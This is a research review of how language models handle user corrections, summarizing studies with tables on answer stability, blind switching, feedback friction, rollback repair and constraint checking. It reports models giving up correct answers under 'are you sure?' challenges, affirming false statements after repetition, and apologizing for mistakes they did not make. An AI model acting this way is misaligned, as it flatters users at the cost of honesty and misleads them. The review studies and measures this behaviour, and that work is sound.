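"Check your percentages" is vague, because it could refer to the 25%, the 10%, the 15% or the way the model combined them. The model may correctly confirm that 25 − 10 = 15 and that 85% of 80 is 68, then report that it found no mistake.

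The user may also point to a step that was right. If the user objects to the discount, the model should find that 25% of 80 is 20 and leave it alone, since changing it would add a second mistake. But the user is right to suspect the total, so the model should then check the other steps.

Finally, some messages look like corrections but change the task. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. The first recipe wasn't wrong. They also used a model to sort feedback from real conversations, and it classified only 47.9% of the cases as feedback that would apply to everyone who asked the same question.

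### Why the wording can't settle it

If the correct answer is 66, a user who says "You combined the discount and the tax wrongly" is right when the model wrote 68 and wrong when it wrote 66. The wording is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the correction is right. A model trained to accept such corrections will therefore give up right answers, and training it to resist them instead will make it keep wrong ones.

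How likely an objection is to be sound depends on the model and the user. Let a be the model's accuracy, u the share of its wrong answers that the user objects to, and v the share of its right answers that the user objects to. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the answer is wrong after an objection is

(1 − a)u / [(1 − a)u + av]

A fairly good critic might object to 60% of wrong answers and only 5% of right ones. If the model is right 80% of the time, an answer the critic objects to has a 75% chance of being wrong. If the model is right 95% of the time, the chance is only 39%, because there are many more right answers to object to by mistake. If the critic objects to right and wrong answers equally often, an objection carries no information. The best policy for a model therefore depends on the difficulty of the question and the quality of the critic, and the model usually lacks information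 about either.

*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) compares models trained only to resist persuasion, only to accept it, or to balance the two. Models trained only to resist adopted misinformation less often than untrained ones, by an average of about 46 percentage points, while those trained only to accept adopted it more often. Training for balance also reduced misinformation. When asked "Are you sure?", a Llama 3.1 70B trained only to accept fell from 65.2% to 55.7% accuracy. The version trained only to resist lost just 0.4 points, but it had started at an average of 43.9%, with very wide variation, so its accuracy was stable but low.

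### Stubborn models and pliable ones

In *Comparing ChatGPT and GPT-4 performance in USMLE soft skill assessments*, an early test on 80 medical exam questions, researchers asked "are you sure?" after each answer. ChatGPT gave up 40 of its 50 right answers and corrected 14 of its 30 wrong ones, so its score dropped from 50 to 24. GPT-4 kept all 72 of its right answers and all 8 of its wrong ones.

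Newer models show the same contrast. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, studied repair, the linguistic term for how people deal with trouble in a conversation. They gave five models 2,511 math problems with an answer and 2,600 without one. Then they continued each conversation in three ways: "Are you sure?", "Are you sure that X is correct?", where X was the model's own answer, and "Shouldn't it be 36?" They chose 36 because it was not the right answer to any of the problems.

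None of these messages is a directed correction. The second repeats the model's answer but doesn't identify which step might be wrong. The study therefore measures how readily models give in, but not how well they use a correction that identifies the error. For the problems that have an answer, the table gives the range across the three messages.

| Model | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected |
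|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.2–99.5% | about 5–10% |
| Phi-4 | 97.0–99.7% | about 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.0–98.3% | 11.8–23.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 70B version | 56.6–69.1% | 62–70% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.1–92.2% | up to 62.1% |

GPT-4o and Phi-4 repeated the same wrong answer in 72% to 82% of cases. The DeepSeek model was much better at correcting mistakes, but it had about 19 right answers for every wrong one, so it lost far more right answers than it gained. The figures for wrong answers are less certain than those for right ones because there were fewer of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, got 98% of these problems right at first, which left only about 50 wrong answers to correct.

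Mistral 7B is an exception to the trade-off between keeping right answers and correcting wrong ones. It kept 63.8% of its right answers after "Are you sure?" and 92.2% when the message included its answer, and the second wording also gave its highest correction rate. In the experiments on unaided review, a change of wording mostly made a model change more or fewer of its answers, right and wrong alike. This result comes from only one small model, but it suggests that the form of a challenge can sometimes help a model tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

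The "second-guesser" in the title comes from the unanswerable problems. The right reply to these is that there is no answer, but Claude gave 36 as the answer 1,127 times. GPT-4o was no more likely to say 36 when the user suggested it. Claude's readiness to reconsider also had a benefit, because it withdrew 34% to 46% of its wrong answers to these problems after the two messages that didn't suggest a number. It second-guessed itself much less on ordinary problems, keeping 98% of its right answers whatever the user wrote.

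### The same challenge again and again

A user who doubts an answer may keep questioning it. He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, simulated this by repeating "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong" for nine turns after each answer, without adding any information. On math questions, "You are wrong" lowered GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy from 31.5% to a low of 19.1% and Gemini 1.5 Flash's from 41.0% to a low of 29.1%. "Are you sure?" lowered each model's accuracy by about five percentage points.

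In a control test, the researchers repeated 500 of the questions to Gemini nine times without a challenge, and its accuracy varied by no more than 2.8 points. So the loss came mainly from the challenges rather than from the repetition or the longer conversation.

Two stronger models received a reworded version of the question with each challenge, for five turns. After "You are wrong", Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 50.0% on math questions, while GPT-4o's fell only from 89.5% to 84.1% on general knowledge questions. The models answered different questions, so the difference can't be attributed to the models alone.

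When a user calls every answer wrong, including the right ones, u equals v. An ideal listener would learn nothing from such a user, and its accuracy would stay the same. The models can't identify such a user from the first objection, but by the fifth or sixth the context contains good evidence.

He and colleagues also estimated the accuracy a model would approach if the challenges continued forever. They used the same formula that Yang and colleagues used for repeated reviews, r / (r + h), where r is the rate at which wrong answers are repaired and h is the rate at which right answers are spoiled. The formula explains why GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy on a set of very hard questions rose by about two points under pressure, from around 10%. A model that switched at random among five options would approach 20%, so a score below that can rise without better reasoning.

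The long-run estimates may be inaccurate. For Gemini under "Are you sure?", the formula gives an accuracy of 25.8%, but the lowest in the actual conversations was 36.4%.

Repeated challenges also did more harm than good in a test of four models on 237 questions in the style of the Chinese nursing exam. According to *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination*, GPT-4o changed 41 right answers to wrong ones over three rounds and corrected 18 wrong ones, while Gemini 2.0 Pro changed 43 and corrected 10. The other two models also lost more right answers than they gained, though Sider Fusion's losses and gains were nearly equal, at 27 and 25.

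### When the user suggests another answer

When a correction suggests an answer, the model can evaluate that answer. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested how 17 models respond to such suggestions in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, using "stick-or-switch" tests on three sets of clinical questions. The model first chooses between two options. Each later message offers one more option and asks the model whether to stick with its answer or switch.

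In one version, the right answer is among the first two options and everything the user suggests afterwards is wrong. A model scores only if it chooses correctly at the start and then resists every suggestion, so even a small chance of error at each step adds up. On difficult cases from medical journals, average accuracy was 52.5% when the models saw all the options together and 38.9% when they came one by one. GPT-5.2 lost only 2.3 points, from 78.5% to 76.2%, while Llama 3.1 70B dropped from 67.2% to 37.8%.

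In another version, the right answer is missing, and the model should choose "None of the Above" and stay with it. This proved much harder. On the same cases, GPT-5.2 held out to the end 49.0% of the time, and the average was 19.8%. (Guo and colleagues describe a drop of 32.7 points from the one-shot test, but the one-shot figures in that comparison are identical to the models' ordinary accuracy, so the size of the drop is doubtful. The final levels are low in any case.)

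The most informative test starts after a model has correctly rejected a wrong option. The user then suggests either the right answer or another wrong one, using the same wording either way. The table shows how often models switched in the journal cases.

| Model | Switched to a wrong option | Switched to the right option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20.1% | 92.9% |
| GPT-4o | 53.0% | 94.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.7% | 93.4% |
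| Qwen3-32B | 47.2% | 47.2% |
| Average of all 17 | 47.7% | 70.6% |

Guo and colleagues call it "blind switching" when a model accepts right and wrong suggestions at nearly the same rate. They see a tendency towards it in most of the models, but their figures support a narrower claim. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B accept far too many wrong suggestions, but they accept right ones much more often, so they are clearly responding to the content. The label fits the three larger Qwen3 models and some of the very small ones. The three Qwen3 models switched about half the time, whatever the user suggested. The test required an immediate answer, and these models might well do better if they could reason first.

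On US exam questions, GPT-5.2 switched to 93.1% of right suggestions and 4.2% of wrong ones. So a model with good knowledge of a subject can accept right suggestions and still reject most wrong ones. But in this test the model only had to recognize the right answer, not find it.

### When the user argues

A false correction is harder to dismiss if it comes with reasons. In *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?*, Wang, Yue and Sun (2023) had ChatGPT debate problems it had solved correctly with a second copy of ChatGPT, which played a user with a wrong solution. In one problem, four friends share seven pizzas of eight slices each. ChatGPT correctly calculated 56 / 4 = 14 slices per person. The simulated user replied that there were 14 slices in total and that each person could have 4. ChatGPT apologized and agreed, although 14 divided by 4 is 3.5.

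The researchers ran each debate twice, once with the model's solution first and once with the user's. On grade-school math, ChatGPT ended up accepting a wrong answer in at least one of the two debates for 41.6% of the problems. Low confidence doesn't explain this, because the rate was still 35.1% for problems that ChatGPT had solved correctly in all nine additional attempts.

They also read 30 of the failed math debates. In half, ChatGPT gave in at once. In 30%, it objected to something unimportant, such as the rounding of the final number, and missed the serious mistake. In the remaining 20%, it misunderstood the user's argument.

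One possible explanation, from *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?*, is that people reward a model during training for admitting a mistake even when it can't tell what the mistake was. The model then learns to apologize whenever an apology seems to fit the conversation. The paper's only evidence for this was ChatGPT's formulaic apologies, because OpenAI had not disclosed the training data. Training a model to defend right answers could fail in the same way if it learns the tone of a good defense but not the reasons for one.

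A University of Arizona study published in *Scientific Reports* in 2026 tested how language models respond to simple repetition and hostile argument. Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues wrote 100 false statements, such as "Cheese is green", and repeated each one 50 times in the same conversation. According to Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, GPT-3.5 affirmed 3 of the statements the first time and 18 the fiftieth time. Across all repetitions, it affirmed false statements in 12.3% of its replies, compared with 0.08% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some conversations alternated between agreement and disagreement.

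In a second experiment, the prompts became steadily more forceful and ended in insults. DeepSeek-R1 affirmed the false statements in 22.2% of its replies, but ScholarPeer's *Repeated Falsehoods Can Make AI Models Change Their Minds* (2026) points out that many of the model's replies were sarcastic and hard to classify.

The researchers also showed the seven models their own false replies in new conversations, and reported that four of the models corrected all of theirs. This result may not hold in the conversation where the mistake was made. The samples were also small. Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected none of its false replies, but it had only four. All seven models are now old, and most of the statements were common knowledge, so the percentages are weak evidence of how current models would handle a disputed calculation.

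### Letting a check decide

A model can avoid the dilemma by treating a correction as a reason to check the named step, then keeping or changing its answer based on what it finds. If the user says "Check how you combined the discount and the tax", the model should go back to the original question and redo that part without using its earlier result. The reduced price is 60, the tax on it is 6, and the total is 66. If the model had written 68, it should correct the total and every later figure that depended on it. If it had already written 66, it should keep that answer and show the user the calculation.

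A fixed instruction can't replace judging each correction on its merits. As *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* points out, a model that always disagreed with the user would never lose a debate in the paper's test, but it would no longer be trying to find the right answer.

Always adopting the result of a check improves a model's accuracy only if the check is right more often than the model's first answers. If the check is right 90% of the time, whether or not the first answer was right, the model will end up 90% accurate, which is an improvement if it started at 80% and a loss if it started at 95%. A good pointer makes the check more reliable because one step is usually easier to get right than a whole problem. If the check and the first answer disagree and the model can't see why, it would do better to work through the step again or tell the user that it is unsure than to pick one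 of the two.

Some corrections concern things that the user knows but the model can't check. A user who says "I meant after 6 p.m." is the best authority on when they want to fly. If the user says that this shop taxes the full price, the total is 68. The model should accept the new total because the facts of the problem have changed, and it should explain that they have, since 66 was the right answer to the original question.

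An experiment can measure this behavior by challenging right and wrong answers in the same way and comparing how often the model changes each. The repair study did this with general doubts, and the stick-or-switch tests did something similar with suggested answers. A good model would change most of its wrong answers and hardly any of its right ones. A high rate of change after sound corrections means little by itself, because a model that always gives in would also have one.

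A model's check of a correction is likely to be least reliable for the mistakes it most needs help fixing. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash compare two revisions of a faulty answer, only one of which had fixed the fault. It preferred the fixed version 87.7% of the time when it had been able to repair the fault without feedback, but only 72.2% of the time when it had needed feedback.

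## How often does pointing to the error bring back the right answer?

Choosing the better of two finished revisions is easier than writing one, but users who point to a mistake usually want the model to write the revision. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how often models succeed at this under favorable conditions, with up to ten rounds of comments from a critic that has the answer key.

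### A critic with the answer key

The experiment uses two models. The first, the solver, answers a question, and software compares the answer with the answer key. If the answer is wrong, the second model writes a comment on it. The solver then tries again, with the question, all its earlier answers and all the comments in its context. The loop ends when the solver answers correctly or runs out of rounds.

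The solvers were Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. These were strong models in early 2025 and are now several generations old. Jiang and colleagues compared three grades of feedback:

- A fixed message tells the solver that its answer was incorrect and asks it to try again.
- The solver model writes the comment itself, after reading the right answer and, where the benchmark has one, a full worked solution.
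- GPT-4.1 mini writes the comment from the same material.

Under the instructions, both kinds of written comment should identify the wrong steps or explain how to reach the right answer, without revealing that answer. If a comment reveals it anyway, software replaces it with "[masked]". On multiple-choice questions the software masks the letter of the right option, and on trivia questions it masks every accepted form of the answer. For multiplication it also masks the partial products, because the solver could otherwise add them up to get the answer.

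This still leaves a wide range of hints. In the paper's main example, Michael has 58 golf balls and loses 23 on Tuesday and 2 more on Wednesday. The model correctly gets 35 for Tuesday but then calculates 58 − 2 = 56. The comment tells it to subtract 2 from 35 instead of from 58, which leaves only 35 − 2 to calculate. A trivia question has no steps to point to, so a comment can only offer clues to a fact the model may not know.

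The nine tasks cover both extremes:

- AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) and MATH-500 (mathematics problems)
- TriviaQA and PopQA (factual questions)
- MMLU and MMLU Pro (multiple-choice questions from many subjects)
- GPQA (graduate-level science questions)
- multiplication of two five-digit numbers, in ordinary arithmetic and in base 16

Only AIME, MATH-500, GPQA and the multiplication tasks came with full solutions. On the others, the critic had just the final answer.

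The loop stops at the first right answer, as in the 2023 self-correction tests that used an answer key. The results therefore show how well models correct wrong answers, but not how they would respond to a critic who is sometimes wrong.

The layout also differs from an ordinary chat because the solver's mistakes never appeared as its own earlier replies. The solver received its earlier attempts as a labeled history inside a single prompt. Jiang and colleagues also tried a conversation format, with the solver's attempts in the user's turns and the comments in the assistant's, but it made little difference.

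### What the detail adds

Detailed comments helped a lot. The table shows the gain in the Llama models' accuracy, in percentage points, when GPT-4.1 mini's comments replaced the fixed message.

| Solver | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +26.7 | +6.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | +33.3 | +13.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +26.7 | +10.6 |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so these gains are eight to ten problems per model. Maverick solved 22 of the 30 with detailed comments and 14 without them. Both versions allow the same number of attempts and keep the failed ones in the context, so the comparison is a fair test of the detail.

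The GPQA results show that the models made little use of the fixed message. Each question has four options, so once three different options have been rejected, only the right one is left. A program that never repeated a rejected option would score 100% by its fourth attempt. Maverick reached 96.5% with detailed comments but only about 86% with the fixed message, which left about 28 of the 198 questions unsolved. Jiang and colleagues found that on multiple-choice questions, models often settled on the same one or two options round after round, even though the context already contained enough information to rule those options out.

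### How many wrong answers came back right

We can tell whether a correction restores the model's accuracy only by comparing the result with its clean-slate answers, so a gain over the fixed message isn't enough. Jiang and colleagues collected clean-slate answers for Llama 3.3 while testing whether models resist feedback more on familiar material. They had it answer each question 100 times and grouped the questions by how often it was right. The table shows accuracy on the first attempt and after the rounds of feedback for the groups it got right least and most often.

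| Task | Right in up to 10% of the 100 answers | Right in at least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 3% → 81% (58 questions) | 98% → 100% (63) |
| TriviaQA | 4% → 75% (122) | 99.1% → 99.7% (650) |
| MMLU Pro | 9% → 70% (257) | 98% → 100% (570) |
| Five-digit multiplication | 5% → 73% (360) | 58% → 85% (26) |

Across all groups, Llama 3.3 eventually corrected 80% of its wrong first answers on GPQA and 72% to 74% on the other three tasks. On questions it could hardly ever answer by itself, it ended far above its clean-slate accuracy, so the comments did more than cancel the effect of its mistake. They gave it information or a method it lacked and, on the multiple-choice questions, more chances to guess.

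Most of the answers that stayed wrong were also in the lowest group: 11 of 18 on GPQA, 30 of 35 on TriviaQA, 78 of 103 on MMLU Pro and 97 of 108 on multiplication. Most of this model's remaining failures were therefore on questions it would probably also have failed in a new chat, so they may not be cases of error drift.

The 26 multiplication problems in the last column are the closest match to error drift. Llama 3.3 had solved each of them at least 90% of the time in a separate run, but four were still wrong after all the feedback. Its first attempt in the experiment was right on only 15 of the 26. At its earlier success rate it should have got about 23 or more, so the two runs probably differed in some other way.

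### The plateau and its target

Accuracy usually rose quickly for two to four rounds, then more slowly. After the last round, even the best models were 15 to 25 points below their target accuracy on AIME and 3 to 8 points below it on GPQA. Jiang and colleagues call this shortfall "feedback friction".

The target is the accuracy of an ideal model that makes full use of all the feedback it receives. It can be below 100%, because even an ideal model might fail if the feedback is wrong. Jiang and colleagues give no formula, but they refer readers to their classification of the failures for the calculation. The most natural reading is

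target = A + (1 − A)f

where A is the accuracy after the last round and f is the share of the remaining failures that they blame on the solver rather than on the feedback or the question. If a model ends at 80% and all its failures are its own, the target is 100%. If half of them come from bad feedback, the target is 90%.

On this reading, the gap between the model and its target is (1 − A)f, the proportion of all questions that count as resistance. The plateau below the target and the classification of the failures would then be the same finding, and both would depend on how well someone can tell resistance from other causes.

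Results on the multiplication tasks varied a great deal. Both Claude models became nearly perfect at ordinary five-digit multiplication. In base 16, no model got above 20%, although the masking for this task hid only the final sum and left the partial products visible. A solver with those products only has to add them up. The models' trouble may therefore lie in base-16 arithmetic itself, in which case the comments could be clear and the solver willing, and the answer would still be wrong. (Jiang and colleagues note that the critic was also weak at base 16, and that the target for this task is lower as a result.)

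### What counts as resistance

Jiang and colleagues used another model, o4-mini, to sort the exchanges in which the two Claude solvers never reached a right answer. The first figure in each cell is for Claude 3.7, and the second is for the same model with extended thinking.

| Task | Resistance | Faulty feedback | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| GPQA | 100% / 85.7% | 0% / 14.3% | 0% / 0% |
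| TriviaQA | 72.4% / 71.7% | 25.0% / 28.3% | 2.6% / 0% |
| MMLU Pro | 64.6% / 62.8% | 28.0% / 30.8% | 7.4% / 6.4% |

Resistance to feedback accounts for 62.8% to 100% of the failures. Faulty feedback was more common on TriviaQA and MMLU Pro, where the critic had no worked solution, than on AIME and GPQA, where it had one. The remaining failures on AIME and GPQA occurred despite good feedback.

Some of the percentages are based on very few cases. If the target on AIME was 100%, a gap of 15 to 25 points is about five to seven problems. On GPQA, 85.7% and 14.3% match six and one out of 7 cases, though the actual counts could be twelve and two out of 14.

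The labels come from a model, o4-mini, but two people checked 50 errors from each task and agreed with it 96% of the time. Since AIME has only 30 problems, its sample must have included multiple errors on the same problem. It is also unclear how much o4-mini read, because the main text describes complete exchanges while the appendix describes the first five rounds.

A larger problem is that the label is ambiguous. The prompt defines this kind of failure as a model not following the feedback, but a model that tries to follow a correction and lacks the skill can look much the same as one that ignores it. The paper's examples differ a lot in this respect.

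In one convincing case, the problem asked for the probability that a random point in a rectangle is closer to the center than to any corner. Llama 4 Scout assumed that the region of such points was a rectangle with sides half as long, and answered 1/4. The comment identified this assumption as false and explained that the region's edges are the perpendicular bisectors of the lines from the center to the corners, which generally run at an angle. Each bisector passes through the middle of a quarter of the rectangle and cuts that quarter in half, so the answer is 1/2. Scout mentioned the bisectors in its next attempt, but treated the region as a square and answered 1/4 again.

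The other example is much weaker. Scout was asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, also known as the Green Revolution, and chose wheat. Scout was then told to look for the crop first targeted for higher yields, but was given no fact that would rule out wheat. It chose wheat again, citing Norman Borlaug's high-yielding varieties. Jiang and colleagues present this as resistance to feedback, but a standard account of the Green Revolution begins with Borlaug's work on wheat in Mexico, so Scout was arguably not wrong to keep its answer after such a vague hint.

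The sample worked solution for ordinary multiplication gives 242,579,910 as the product of 19,365 and 12,534, but the partial products on the same page add up to 242,720,910. The mistake is probably in the illustration and not in the answer key, because the Claude models' scores were near-perfect.

None of this removes the main result. Maverick's failure to eliminate options on GPQA doesn't depend on any labels, and neither do its eight unsolved AIME problems. How much of the plateau comes from models failing to use a correction they could have used is less certain, and the 100% for AIME shouldn't be taken as a precise measurement. (Confidence explains part of it. Answers that a model gave in nearly every sample were the hardest to correct, as Jiang and colleagues found, although the token probability of its first answer was a poor guide.)

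### Deleting the wrong step

The results of an older experiment seem more hopeful. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested separately whether models can find an error and whether they can correct one that someone else has found.

The first test used 2,186 step-by-step solutions by PaLM 2, a Google model of that time. The tasks were sorting words alphabetically, tracking objects that people swap, logical deduction, arithmetic, and closing a series of brackets in the right order. For four of the tasks, at least three people looked for the first wrong step in each solution, and they agreed almost perfectly. For the bracket task, a program did most of the checking.

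Models did much worse on the task. GPT-4 had the best overall score, 52.87%, when the researchers asked about each step separately. PaLM 2 never scored above 25% overall. Letting GPT-4 reason before judging each step raised its score on the swapped objects from 65.33% to 90.67% but lowered its score on logical deduction from 67.67% to 10.33%. Tyen and colleagues suspect that the more text a model writes about each step, the more chances it has to report a mistake where there is none.

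For the second test, they gave PaLM 2 the benefit of the human labels. The procedure was a rollback, which means that software deletes the text from the error locus onward and the model generates it again:

1. PaLM 2 writes a solution at a temperature of 0.
2. Software removes the first wrong step and everything after it.
3. PaLM 2 writes that step again at a temperature of 1, reading only the original prompt and the steps before the mistake.
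4. Because the model often wrote the same step again, the software draws up to eight versions and looks for one that differs from the original.
5. PaLM 2 completes the solution from the new step at a temperature of 0.

The model never receives a message that it made a mistake. In the coat example, the software would delete the line that subtracts 10% from 25% to get 15%, along with the total of 68, leaving only the question in the model's input. The software would then look for a version of the next step that didn't subtract the percentages. That version could be "25% of 80 is 20", which leads to the right total, or a new mistake.

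For comparison, the researchers repeated the procedure from a randomly chosen step. The table shows how many wrong answers became right and how many right answers became wrong.

| Task | Wrong → right, true location | Wrong → right, random location | Right → wrong, true location | Right → wrong, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.53% | 11.76% | 11.11% | 15.56% |
| Swapped objects | 43.92% | 20.39% | 6.67% | 6.67% |
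| Logical deduction | 36.86% | 21.57% | 11.43% | 13.33% |
| Arithmetic | 18.04% | 10.59% | 0% | 8.89% |
| Brackets | 18.06% | 5.16% | 6.82% | 15.91% |

Knowing the true location roughly doubled the number of repairs on most tasks and more than tripled it on the brackets. The random version also helped, partly because a random step can be the one with the mistake or an earlier one. Deleting from an earlier step still removes the mistake, but it also makes the model replace a correct step. The brackets had the longest solutions, about 24 steps on average, so a random choice was least likely to hit the mistake there.

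The table includes right answers because a solution can contain a wrong step and still reach the right answer. In one of the word-sorting solutions, PaLM 2 left "hypochlorite" out of an intermediate list but put it in the correct place at the end. Rollback regenerates the solution from the wrong step, so it can replace a right answer with a wrong one. On the swapped objects, it would raise a model's accuracy from 50% to 68.6% but lower it from 99% to 92.8%.

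Repair rates are lower than the paper's title may suggest. Even when the model was correctly told where its first mistake was, more than half of the wrong answers on every task stayed wrong, as did more than four in five on the arithmetic and bracket tasks. The model had one new attempt, in which it could make a different mistake at the same step or a new one later.

The method also needs reasonably accurate labels. When Tyen and colleagues simulated less accurate labels, the method gained more on wrong answers than it lost on right ones for most tasks once 60% to 70% of the labels were correct. A small model they trained to find errors was at most 37.67% accurate on tasks it hadn't trained on.

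### Removing a mistake and commenting on it

Tyen and colleagues conclude that models can correct an error when given its location, while Jiang and colleagues find that models resist corrections that explain the error in detail. Both findings can hold because the models worked from different contexts. After a rollback, the context contains the question and the correct steps, with no wrong answer to copy. In the feedback loop, the wrong attempt stays in the context, followed by the comment on it. Each further failure adds another attempt and comment, so the context may contain ten failed attempts by the last round.

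A good comment can therefore help by giving the model new information, but each failed attempt still in the context gives it another example of the old mistake. In the pigeonholing experiments, small models got worse as the number of wrong answers in their context grew, which suggests that this harm can be large. Rollback avoids the harm but loses the comment's information, so the model has to find a better step without knowing what was wrong with the old one.

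The success rates don't show that rollback works better. PaLM 2 corrected 18% to 44% of its wrong answers with one rollback, and Llama 3.3 corrected 72% to 80% of its wrong answers over several rounds of comments. The conclusions differ largely because the researchers chose different standards. To Tyen and colleagues, 44% looked like a success because they compared their results with the original answers and with a random location, while 80% looked like a failure to Jiang and colleagues, who compared theirs with an ideal model.

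We also can't conclude from these rates that comments work better. The studies used different models and tasks, one allowed a single new attempt and the other up to ten, and the comments often described a method as well as the location of the mistake. A direct comparison would use the same model, the same wrong solutions and the same number of attempts under three conditions: a comment added after the mistake, the mistake deleted without comment, and the mistake deleted with the comment added. If the third condition worked best, the comment would be useful and the old text harmful. If the second worked as well as the third, the comment would add nothing once the mistake was deleted.

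### Sending back the conflicting constraints

Some systems can generate corrections by having a program check the model's work. Kawada (2026), in *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning*, built a benchmark of 816 problems in which the user adds constraints over four to ten turns. The model has to fill in a logic grid, schedule events or seat people around a table, and each turn it must give a complete answer that satisfies all the constraints so far.

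A language model also records each new constraint in a running list, and a logic program checks whether they can all be true together. If they can't, the program finds a minimal conflicting set, a group of constraints that conflict but would stop conflicting if any one of them were removed. For example, suppose the list says that the meeting comes before the test, the test comes before the review, the review comes before the meeting, and lunch is at noon. The first three form a minimal conflicting set. Such a set narrows the search for the mistake to a few entries but doesn't show which of them is wrong.

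Kawada compared a repair method that sends these sets back to the model with three methods without a repair step: answering directly, reasoning briefly first, and answering with the list in view. The table shows the percentage of turns answered correctly and how often each type of problem triggered a repair message.

| Model | Best method without repair | With repair | Messages about conflicting constraints | Messages about answers that broke the list |
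|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.2% | 30.0% | 1 | 12,089 |
| Qwen3-32B | 31.4% | 38.2% | 212 | 10,489 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 53.7% | 68.7% | 2 | 5,300 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 53.9% | 62.7% | 4 | 6,255 |

Repair gave the best result for every model, but the conflicting sets can't be the main reason. The software sent a conflicting set only when the list contradicted itself, which happened one to four times in 5,672 turns for three of the four models. gpt-oss-20b, which improved the most, received two. Nearly all the other messages reported that the answer was incomplete, badly formatted or in conflict with the list. Repair was also the only method that gave the model a second and third attempt, so some of the improvement may come from the extra attempts alone.

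On Qwen3-32B, where contradictions were common enough to study, the sets did not work well. They came up in 87 turns, and after repair the list was consistent in only 17% of those turns and the answer was right in 7%.

The way the system keeps its list of constraints may explain this. Kawada generated the problems so that the user's own constraints never conflict, so a contradiction means that the system recorded something wrongly. A repair records the latest turn again but keeps every entry from earlier turns. If the bad entry is an old one, the model can't delete it, even when it has been shown exactly which constraints conflict. Morosini and colleagues' flight assistant had the same problem, since its list of constraints could only grow.

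After repair, 98% to 100% of the remaining errors were answers that contradicted a list that was itself consistent. In one seating problem, the user puts Karen in seat 3 on the first turn, and a model answering without repair moves her to seat 4 on the fourth turn. Kawada calls this "satisfiable drift" and describes it as forgetting.

That description fits the Karen example, but it may not fit most of the errors. With the repair method, the list of earlier constraints was in the model's context each time. The models may have found it hard to satisfy every constraint at once. Their accuracy with repair was 35% to 87% on scheduling but only 12% to 39% on seating, where moving one person can break several constraints. Some failures may also come from the benchmark. In one example, the model breaks a rule about event length that Kawada describes as implicit. In another, the paper wrongly treats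 seats 5 and 1 at a round table for seven as neighbors.

Accuracy also fell over the turns, from 93% on the first to 40% on the tenth for gpt-oss-120b. But the later turns have more constraints, and a model that satisfied each constraint 93% of the time, regardless of what came before, would satisfy twelve together only about 42% of the time. Measuring how much the conversation itself contributes to the drop would require giving the model all twelve constraints in a fresh context.

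The messages about broken constraints said that the answer conflicted with the list but didn't name the constraint or the misplaced person, so they were not directed corrections. After such a message, the final answer was right in 4% to 33% of turns, depending on the model. The two Qwen models were right in 4% and 5.5% of turns, compared with 65.5% and 69.8% after a message that the answer was incomplete, which is an easier fault to find and fix. Kawada proposes that the software instead list the constraints that the answer breaks, such as "Karen must be in seat 3". This would show the model what to change, though it would still have to find a seating plan that satisfies all the other constraints.

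## Why does a correct correction fail?

Suppose the user writes that the tax on the coat applies to the reduced price, and the model answers 68 again. It may be copying the old calculation, which is still in its context. It may still rate that calculation as correct, perhaps because it is very confident or the subject is very familiar. It may fix the step the user named but not recalculate the total. Or it may be unable to do the calculation.

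Researchers have tested most of these explanations, though seldom with directed corrections. The largest test concerns copying.

### Wrong drafts in the prompt

Cheng and colleagues gave 11 reasoning models problems, each with a wrong solution, which they call a draft. The eight tasks were four sets of competition mathematics problems (AIME and HMMT, 2024 and 2025), the GPQA science questions, MMLU-Redux (multiple-choice questions from many subjects), a test of reasoning about code, and a number puzzle. Because of the cost, they tested GPT-5 and two Gemini models only on the mathematics.

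For each task, the drafts came from the three open models that did best on it without a draft. The researchers kept only problems that these three models together solved at least twice and failed at least twice. That left 10 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems and 569 of 2,629 MMLU-Redux questions. The prompt asked the model to check the draft step by step, judge it correct or incorrect, and then write a full solution, reusing any sound ideas. Each model answered every problem 16 times in each condition.

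| Model and task | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, AIME 2024 | 51.9% | 17.5% | 21.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | 65.0% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| Nemotron-32B, MMLU-Redux | 67.3% | 32.7% | 20.1% |
| GPT-5, AIME 2025 | 87.5% | 81.7% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, AIME 2024 | 98.8% | 98.8% | 95.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, HMMT 2024 | 21.9% | 22.3% | 27.0% |

In mathematics, one wrong draft cost the eight open models about 15 percentage points on average, but cost GPT-5 and the Gemini models less than 3. GPT-5's drop on AIME 2025 amounts to 12 fewer right answers out of 208, so a single problem could account for it. Gemini 3 Pro got 158 of 160 answers right both with and without one draft. (Half of the figures for the two Gemini models are identical to two decimal places, including all three for AIME 2025, so some may be copying errors.)

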